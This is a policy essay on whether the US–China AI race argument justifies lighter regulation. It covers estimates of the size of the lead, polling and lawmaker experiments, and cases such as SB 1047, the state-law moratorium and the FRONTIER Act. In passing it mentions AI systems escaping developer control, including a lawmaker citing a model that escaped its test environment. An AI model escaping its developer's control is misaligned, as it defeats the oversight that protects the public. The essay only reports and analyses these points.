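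Chinese AI laboratories describe their goals differently from the country's planners. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. They have had much less money for this than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

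Chinese leaders also use competitive language. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. The computer scientist Gao Wen has written in the *People's Daily* that AI is a commanding height in the competition between major powers. According to Abiri, Beijing also trades oversight for speed, though more narrowly than Washington does. China's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's licensing requirement but kept the political censorship.

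This evidence has two limits. China's leaders deliberate in private, so a secret decision to race would not appear in a published plan. The critics of the race story are also not independent of one another. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Abiri cites him, as do Rendall and colleagues.

People who think the race is real can make a stronger case by arguing that China's intentions may not matter much than by quoting Xi. If a Chinese laboratory stays a few months behind the Americans while trying to build useful products, it will reach dangerous capabilities a few months after they do, regardless of the goals in the Five-Year Plan. This is a good reason to worry about Chinese AI, but a weaker reason to abandon American rules, since a country that isn't trying hard to be first is less likely to take advantage of a short American delay.

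### Company lead and country lead

A lead held by OpenAI or Google helps the United States only to the extent that Americans can use it. For military purposes they probably can, because the models run largely in American data centres and Washington can decide who uses them, as it showed with its June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. But a company can obstruct military use, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

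The connection is looser in the wider economy, where a country gains from using AI whether or not it built the best model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicts that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Many of these models are Chinese. If this continues, American firms could get much of the economic benefit of AI from Chinese models, and Chinese factories could get it without China ever having the best model. China seems to be betting on that benefit with its AI+ plan.

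How much a delay sets the country back also depends on competition among the American companies. If a regulator delays one of them and the others carry on, the country loses only the difference between the best model and the next best. A rule that binds all of them comes closest to delaying the country as much as it delays the companies.

### How much rules slow companies down

China does restrain its own AI companies, contrary to what Sacks's remark about Biden's order implied. It has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, and developers must pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public. The assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Once companies knew what paperwork to file, most of the leading Chinese models passed in weeks, and by March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services.

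Those same companies closed most of the gap with the Americans while the rules applied, though they might have caught up faster without them. The Chinese rules govern what a company offers the public, so Baidu's engineers could keep working while they waited. A rule that stopped a company from training its next model would presumably slow it down much more.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed companies up. His evidence comes mostly from other industries, and some of it is weak. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms can test products under supervision, and firms that completed their tests there attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the sandbox may have admitted better firms in the first place. He also notes that the American drug regulator cut its median review from 26.6 months to 9.9. That was a big improvement for drug companies,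 but a frontier AI company that waited 9.9 months could lose its whole lead. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

The companies have not shown that regulation would slow them much either. OpenAI's submission cites 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year, but a bill imposes no delay unless it passes, and many were unrelated to frontier models. The submission does not estimate how many days any of the bills would add to a release. How much a rule slows a company depends mostly on whether development can continue during any review the rule requires, so it is hard to judge whether regulation in general causes long delays.

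### Two weeks against three months or nine

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Most estimates of the lead compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run. This is a rough stand-in for comparing China with America, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The comparison also leaves out anything either side has built but not released.

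In the newest estimate, which is also among the shortest, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The research group Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months for early 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate.

The gap looks wider on harder or less familiar tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts it at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch's figure for cyber skills in October 2026 was six to seven months. The LessWrong comparison found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more informative, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never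 seen.

Even well-informed people find the gap hard to judge. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, called it a true frontier model and the closest that open models had come since R1.

Suppose the American lead is three months in the short case and nine months in the long case, and a new rule makes American companies test each model for two weeks before releasing it. If they keep developing the next model during testing, every release comes out two weeks late, but the delays do not add up. In the short case, the lead the public sees falls from about 13 weeks to 11, while the lead inside the laboratories stays the same.

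Suppose that each test also holds up work on the next model, that the companies release four models a year, and that Chinese companies face no delays. America would then lose eight weeks of its lead each year. The short lead would be gone in about 20 months and the long one in almost five years.

| | Lead of 3 months (13 weeks) | Lead of 9 months (39 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| After a single two-week delay | 11 weeks | 37 weeks |
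| After a year in which four delays add up | 5 weeks | 31 weeks |
| Chance that a two-week delay costs America first place | about 8% | about 3% |

The last row is for people who hold the dominance doctrine and care only about who reaches some decisive level of AI first. For them, losing two weeks matters only if China would otherwise have arrived less than two weeks after America. Nobody knows what the lead will be then, so suppose it is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice today's figure. For the short lead, the range is 0 to 26 weeks, so the chance of a lead under two weeks is 2 in 26, or about 8 per cent. For the long lead, it is 2 in 78.

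### What the rule is worth

These odds determine how much a rule must reduce the risk of disaster to be worth having. If losing the race would be exactly as bad as the disaster, then with the short lead the rule must cut the disaster's probability by more than about 8 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from two weeks of testing. Someone who gives the dominance doctrine only a 30 per cent chance of being true would need a cut of a little over 2 points. If that person also thinks the disaster would be ten times worse than losing, for example because it would kill most people, a fifth of a point is enough.

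So the race argument is strong against a rule that does little good, particularly if the lead is short and the rule delays development, but much weaker against a rule that substantially reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Most of the disagreement is about how likely and how bad the catastrophe would be, which facts about China cannot settle.

Abiri thinks racing without rules makes a country less safe even if it wins, because it gains a few months' advantage but takes on a permanent danger. He expects cyber attacks and disinformation in the near term. He fears that models will later help small groups make biological weapons, and that companies, each afraid of coming second, will then deploy systems they cannot control.

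His evidence that AI spreads quickly somewhat weakens his own position, because if the American lead is too short to be worth protecting, an American rule can protect people only for that short time. If anyone can download a model with the same cyber skills four to seven months later, the rule does not keep those skills from criminals for long. It might still give developers time to repair vulnerable software, and it would matter a good deal more if the danger were the American model itself escaping its developer's control.

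Aschenbrenner responds to people who fear losing control of AI by arguing that a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country comfortably in front could "cash in" part of its lead to make its systems safe, but a country a week ahead could not. The argument is attractive, and it supports safety rules as long as the lead is large enough to give some up. It also explains how Anthropic can consistently favour both chip controls and some regulation, since the controls are meant to widen the lead and the rules use some of it up.

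Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead to make AI safer. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligent AI would do what people want. They add that China might attack to stop America from getting that far ahead, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

### Limits and guardrails

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of it.

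This is hard to reconcile with the view that America cannot afford any delay, which the same company argued at length to the White House in 2025. It fits better with a conditional version of the race argument, in which a company will slow down if its rivals do. America would keep its lead if Chinese laboratories accepted the same limits, but if they refused, every week an American company spent waiting at a limit would shorten that lead, just as a week of compulsory testing would.

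The proposal may also require little of OpenAI. It suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Until laboratories agree on a measure and one of them waits, the proposal is better evidence of what OpenAI now wants to say publicly than of what it would give up.

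The talks between Trump and Xi count against the race argument's assumption that China would never accept restraint. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The rivalry can still be real, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they went on building missiles. China's rules for its own companies are stronger evidence that it will sometimes put control ahead of speed, because they have already delayed a Chinese product, while nothing the two presidents have announced would delay a model in either country.

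## Whether the race argument persuades voters and lawmakers

The race argument helps AI companies only if it changes what officials do. Persuading people that America should lead the world in AI is not enough, because a voter can want that lead and still want strict rules. A legislator can also believe that a rule would help China a little and vote for it anyway, perhaps because constituents are angry about data centres. Most researchers have asked only whether people care about the lead. Fewer have asked whether people would give up rules to keep it, and hardly any have studied how legislators respond to the argument.

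### How much Americans care about leading

In spring 2025 RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. RAND paid for the survey from its own income and charitable gifts.

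People sound less enthusiastic when they choose between words instead of numbers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important and 22 per cent not too important or not at all important. The two surveys' results may be consistent, since 77 per cent of Pew's respondents thought leadership at least somewhat important, but someone who finds it "somewhat important" might not give up much for it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 per cent against 34), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

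RAND and Pew asked about leadership by itself, whereas the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults in late September 2026 to rate the importance of several aims for the government's AI policy. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that the parties largely agreed on human control and workers but differed more on competition with other countries.

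Many Americans also see the race differently from how the companies describe it. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was ahead, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure, although most measurements put American models several months ahead. Someone who thinks the United States is already behind may want it to move faster, or may see no lead to protect.

### Choosing between rules and the lead

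Support for regulating AI is very high when pollsters don't mention China and tends to fall when they do. How far it falls depends on the wording, which the pollsters and their sponsors choose.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). America's New Majority Project, founded by the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same people the same question before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership in AI. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm with mostly Democratic and progressive clients. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 poll by the news organisation Politico.

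| What respondents heard about China | For rules or limits | Against | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% want more regulation | 12% want less | Navigator Research |
| Nothing | 66% would limit rapid AI development | 19% would allow it | America's New Majority Project |
| The same question again, after the pollster raised the threat of Chinese leadership | 50% | 33% | America's New Majority Project |
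| Stricter rules could give China the lead | A majority | A minority | Swartz |
| Slowing down to reduce the risk could mean falling behind | Opinion split | Opinion split | Goddard |

Gingrich's project provides the clearest measure of the argument's effect. After respondents considered the threat from China, the margin in favour of limits shrank from 47 points to 17, and the share who wanted limits fell by about a quarter. The argument therefore changes many people's minds, but not enough to make rapid development the majority view. The design probably overstates the effect, because respondents heard no rebuttal, which an opponent would offer in a real debate. The project also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the change may have come from asking again.

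Politico's poll is the best evidence that the argument works on people who are already worried. In it, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind was acceptable to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Change Research found more support for restraint. Even among Republicans, more supported regulation than opposed it when the question mentioned losing the lead to China. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since "stricter rules" could mean a safety test or a privacy law, while "slowing down" is the effect that supporters of the race argument say such rules would have.

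In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. A company that cites only one of these findings can therefore give a misleading impression of public opinion, even if it reports that finding accurately.

The same caution applies to surveys from the other side. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published in Semafor, reports on a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. Many of the artists it represents fear for their jobs. The survey found AI guardrails and copyright protection more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. A person can hold both views, so the ranking does not show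 which one people would give up if they had to choose.

### An experiment with the public

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who both study the politics of AI, tested messages about the race on Americans in an experiment published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the details. They told every respondent that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, and everyone else read one of three short news articles:

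- A pro-nationalist article quoted a senior national security official and called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Another warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

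The pro-nationalist article made little difference. The article that quoted Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, while the one that quoted Hawking had no clear effect. Both carried the same warning, so the result may depend on who was quoted or the exact wording, or partly on chance.

This is weak evidence that the race argument fails with the public. The control group had already read that a race with China was under way, so the pro-nationalist article had little to add. And Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and cooperation, not about regulation. Many respondents did not see the two policies as mutually exclusive. Of those who agreed with cooperation, 29 per cent also agreed with more military investment, and there was almost no correlation between agreement with the two statements (−0.05).

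### Emails to state legislators

The largest experiment on lawmakers took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email offered a story, expert information or only some background about the think tank, and framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

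The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar sign-ups and attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that engagement was 28 per cent higher with expert information than with background alone, and 34 per cent higher with a story. These are relative increases, so if 3 offices in 100 had responded to the background email, about 4 in 100 would have responded to a story.

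*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) found that legislators who were emailed about AI were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. A story about a wrongful arrest drew as many clicks as the race with China. But a click doesn't show how a legislator would vote, since they might open a fact sheet about China in order to argue with it. The emails also came from a non-partisan think tank offering a webinar, and legislators may respond differently to a company making the race argument, which usually wants something from them.

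A follow-up survey of the same legislators drew answers from 129 offices, about 2 per cent. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that 65 per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 per cent said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern which innovators should take more seriously, while the others said that the benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks not too hard to address. Republicans were nearly as likely as Democrats to put the risks first (70 per cent against 76).

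The parties differed more over how to regulate and whom to consult. Two thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, but only 38 per cent of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also much more inclined than Democrats to rank private companies highly as groups worth listening to on AI. A company that makes the race argument to Republican legislators therefore starts with an advantage, regardless of their views on China. However, so few legislators replied that these figures may mainly describe those who already took an interest in AI.

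### How senators and witnesses talked

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three common beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. She calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

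Speakers mentioned other countries for different purposes. William Dally of Nvidia said that senators had to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, used China as a warning about regulation and urged senators not to copy its state-driven approach. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, wanted AI that strengthened open societies and democracy, and worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, a concern that could justify more rules as easily as fewer.

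Leach argues that industry witnesses laid out these ideas and senators then took them up, but her examples do not show that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally appeared at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Fewer than half of the 21 witnesses worked for technology companies when they testified, although several others had done so before. Leach also chose representative passages and did not count how often each idea came up. Her study is good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar terms, but senators could have picked up those terms from intelligence briefings or the news.

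Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, found something similar in earlier policy debates. Officials gave ethics a good deal of attention, but some of it was superficial, and they tended to treat ethics as part of their concerns about innovation and competition with other countries.

### Quiet politics

The race argument's popularity in Washington is odd if most voters want rules even if those rules somewhat reduce the US lead over China. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), political scientist Pepper Culpepper's study of how European countries and Japan set their rules on corporate takeovers, offers a possible explanation. He argued that business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore, because companies understand these technical issues better than politicians do and no politician expects to lose a seat over them. Once voters start paying attention, politicians have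 more reason to defy business.

Some of the evidence on AI fits this explanation. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress took AI's risks too lightly, and wanted new regulations. But Navigator Research found that voters gave AI a lower priority than inflation and the economy, so a politician may lose few votes by disappointing them on AI. Voters also lack an obvious alternative, since 39 per cent in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party.

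Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Lawmakers tended to talk more about AI after the public did. But the public seemed to influence how lawmakers framed AI only when it discussed economics, not ethics. Twitter users are a poor sample of voters, and they and lawmakers may have been reacting to the same news. Still, the pattern suggests that lawmakers can notice public interest in AI without adopting the public's concerns.

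Other evidence conflicts with the idea that the race argument works out of public view. President Trump made the argument himself in 2026 when he rejected calls to slow AI down, and data centres became a prominent issue in that autumn's election campaigns. State legislators' answers to the 2021 survey were also close to the public's answers in polls. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a Cobb County Courier article by political scientists who ran a national poll in April 2025, found that lawmakers of both parties who chose to permit AI regulation were in line with most Americans.

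Some officials may also be following their own party's voters. Republican voters care more about leading in AI than other voters do, and Republicans held the White House and Congress when the race argument was most prominent. Voter opinion explains officials' speeches about the race better than it explains light regulation, because 61 per cent of Republicans in a Navigator poll wanted more rules.

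Culpepper's theory probably explains more about decisions that few voters notice, such as the conditions on an export licence, than about a widely reported bill. Even in these less visible decisions, a company may win because of its expertise or its allies' campaign money, and an official may then cite China because it is a respectable reason to give in public.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested whether the race argument changes a legislator's position on an actual AI bill. Nobody seems to have compared how officials respond when the argument comes from a company that stands to gain and when it comes from an intelligence agency with no commercial interest. There is more research on the public. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, examines the broader question of how rivalry affects what Americans and Chinese people want from new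 technology.

A researcher could send some legislators a letter about a bill, send others the same letter with a paragraph about China added, and record who supports the bill. If a tenth would support it without that paragraph, a trial on all of the roughly 7,300 state legislative offices would usually detect a change of two percentage points. Congress has only 535 voting members, so the same trial there would often miss changes smaller than about seven points, and much smaller changes can decide a close vote.

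## Regulatory forbearance

Nobody has tested the race argument on a real AI bill, so the best evidence of its effect comes from officials' past decisions. Many of these are cases of regulatory forbearance, in which a government chooses not to make, apply or enforce a rule.

### What counts as forbearance

The political scientist Alisha Holland studied Latin American politicians who let street vendors and squatters stay where the law forbade them. In *Forbearance as Redistribution* (2017), she defined forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". This section also counts decisions not to pass laws, because that is what AI companies have mostly asked for. The leniency must still be deliberate, so the definition excludes a state that doesn't enforce its laws because it cannot afford inspectors.

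Regulatory forbearance differs from repeal, such as Trump's revocation of Biden's 2023 order on AI, because the rule remains in place. An official who declines to enforce a rule can start enforcing it at any time, which gives her leverage over the company that she would lose if the rule were repealed.

Forbearance can result from regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, or from a sincere judgement that the rule is bad. A governor's veto looks the same from outside in either case. An official who sincerely accepts the race argument is not captured, and her forbearance may be good policy if the argument is right.

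Evidence that the race argument caused a decision would show that someone made the argument about that rule beforehand, that the decision-maker gave it as a reason, and that the decision would probably have gone the other way without it. Most claims fail on the last point. The industry spends heavily on elections and lobbying, many Republicans dislike regulation of any kind, and a company that sells in every state has a commercial reason to fear fifty different laws. Any of these could produce forbearance even if China had no AI industry.

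### California's SB 1047

The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Legislators passed the bill in August 2024.

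OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the federal government should regulate frontier models because AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security. He also warned that engineers would leave California. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill.

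Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His veto message did not mention China.

The companies made a version of the race argument, but Newsom did not repeat it, and his veto has other plausible explanations. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had spoken out against the bill, and worry about losing jobs and tax revenue to Texas would alone have been reason enough to veto it. He may have found the national security argument persuasive in private, but the public record can be explained without it.

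### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. This time supporters made competition with China their leading argument. IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* quotes Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy writers who had urged Congress to act because competition with China for "global AI supremacy" was intensifying. That month Altman told a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that he could not see how OpenAI would comply with fifty sets of rules.

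Some supporters of a moratorium had reasons unrelated to China. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed a broad state AI law the year before, and his spokesman told IAPP that Polis supported a moratorium because it would give Congress time to find "a true 50-state solution". Altman's complaint about fifty sets of rules would also have made sense without Chinese competitors.

The House passed the budget bill by one vote, but this is little evidence of members' views on AI, because they were also voting on taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained the moratorium. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* recounts that supporters in the Senate cut the pause from ten years to five before senators voted 99–1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because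 even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed. Still, he is unlikely to have given up if he had had the votes to keep it.

House leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and warned that without it "China will easily catch us", as quoted in FeedBagel's *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*. Supporters also made a financial case. S&P Global (2025) cited a technology trade association's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. That is $60 billion a year, about eighteen times federal spending on AI contracts in 2022, so most of the supposed saving would have to come from something other than cheaper purchasing.

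The annual defence bill was a good place to test whether the race argument alone could get preemption of state AI laws through Congress. The members who write the bill work on China regularly, Congress passes one every year, and the president had made the argument himself. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described a powerful coalition of technology companies backed by Sacks, the White House adviser. But in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

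Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* took the two failures as proof that voters and legislators will not accept little or no regulation. That may go too far, since Congress also failed to regulate. But as Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) noted, the proposal would have overridden most state laws without replacing them with a federal framework. It offered Republicans with safety-minded or child-protection constituencies only a better position against China, which did not win over enough of them.

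### The December 2025 executive order

After Congress refused to preempt state AI laws, Trump did what he could by executive order. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws could also lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

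Trump explicitly made the race argument in the order, writing that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* also lists the order's concerns about compliance costs, interstate commerce and slower innovation, and Trump complained that some states were forcing ideological bias into models.

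It is much less clear whether Trump needed the race argument. He disliked regulation in general, and his AI adviser was a technology investor who opposed most AI rules. Trump probably wanted lighter rules anyway, and the race with China gave him a better public reason for them.

The order also achieved less than its wording implied. A president cannot preempt state law by himself; he needs Congress or a court ruling. California's frontier safety law took effect three weeks after the order, and Illinois legislators later passed their own. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from writing bills, but there is no way to count how many.

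### From a pause to a bargain

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national AI law that would preempt state laws and offer almost nothing in return. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the proposal would shield developers from some lawsuits and create no new federal rulemaking agency, and that it drew praise from the industry.

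Attitudes changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how administration officials who had dismissed the risks of AI for months began to consider mandatory licences for frontier models. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Mythos led her to work with Jay Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill.

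In return for the three-year override of state laws, their June draft would require large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also give the Commerce Department's testing centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

The draft blocked state laws "specifically regulating" development, so its effect on the states depended on how courts read those two words. Bullock argues that courts would probably look at what a law does and not only at what it claims to regulate. The draft would then override far more than the frontier safety laws of three states, including, for example, a Texas ban on developing systems meant to produce child abuse material. Bullock thought the federal half of the draft was the best yet proposed, but that the draft as a whole was still worse than nothing. The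 Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opponents in industry, civil society and the unions.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower version as the FRONTIER Act.

| | Moratorium (Senate version, 2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would block | Most laws aimed at AI | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
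| Duration | 5 years | 3 years | No end date |
| Federal duties in exchange | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, and emergency orders to suspend a model |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It leaves states free to protect children, apply general laws and set rules for their own use of AI. It would also bar any official, including the president, from restricting a model as an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure, which involves a hearing and a court. Companies lacked this protection in June, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models.

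Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the market in licensed auditors would take years to build. Developers would also have a year to publish a safety plan. If courts decided that the bill blocks existing state laws as well as future ones, a company in California could have fewer duties during that year than it has now.

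The sponsors still talked about China, or at least about rivals, but they used the competition to argue for regulation, while companies had used it to argue against regulation. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised that the bill would keep America the global leader. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that the country needs both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries, and she cited a model that had just escaped its developer's test environment.

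The bill then stalled. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee session on the bill in September. By early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action beyond the bill's referral to two committees. As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

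### The state laws that passed

While Congress argued, three states passed frontier safety laws. Newsom signed California's on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. New York followed in December, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought its bill closer to California's. Illinois passed its law in 2026. All three laws require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

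These laws are evidence against the view that the race argument is very powerful. Newsom signed California's eight months after DeepSeek's R1 frightened Washington, when fear of Chinese AI was if anything stronger than when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Unlike SB 1047, the new law had no shutdown requirement and no special liability for disasters, and it drew on the advice of an expert panel that Newsom convened after the veto. These differences support the simple explanation that he vetoed SB 1047 because he disliked its contents.

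The laws also require little. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal document that describes its precautions in general terms. In Illinois, developers pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. The laws themselves therefore show some forbearance, in the duties that legislators left out. The texts don't show whether the companies' warnings about China had anything to do with those omissions.

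Anthropic endorsed the California law before it passed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. OpenAI had told the White House in 2025 that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. If it had believed that every state law gave China an advantage, it would have had no reason to support another. OpenAI's endorsement makes most sense if it mainly worried about having to comply with fifty different laws, a commercial concern unrelated to China. A company that already complies with California's law loses very little if Illinois requires nearly the same thing.

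Others in the industry kept fighting regulation. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reports that an industry-backed political group made Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law, one of its first targets. The group's advocacy arm favoured preemption even without new federal consumer protections, on the theory that courts can deal with harms after they happen.

### Copyright

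OpenAI asked for five things in 2025, and it relied most on competition with China when arguing for freedom to train on copyrighted works. Trump accepted the argument. When he launched the AI Action Plan that July, he said that companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learned from, and that China did not make its companies do so. But the plan contained no copyright exception.

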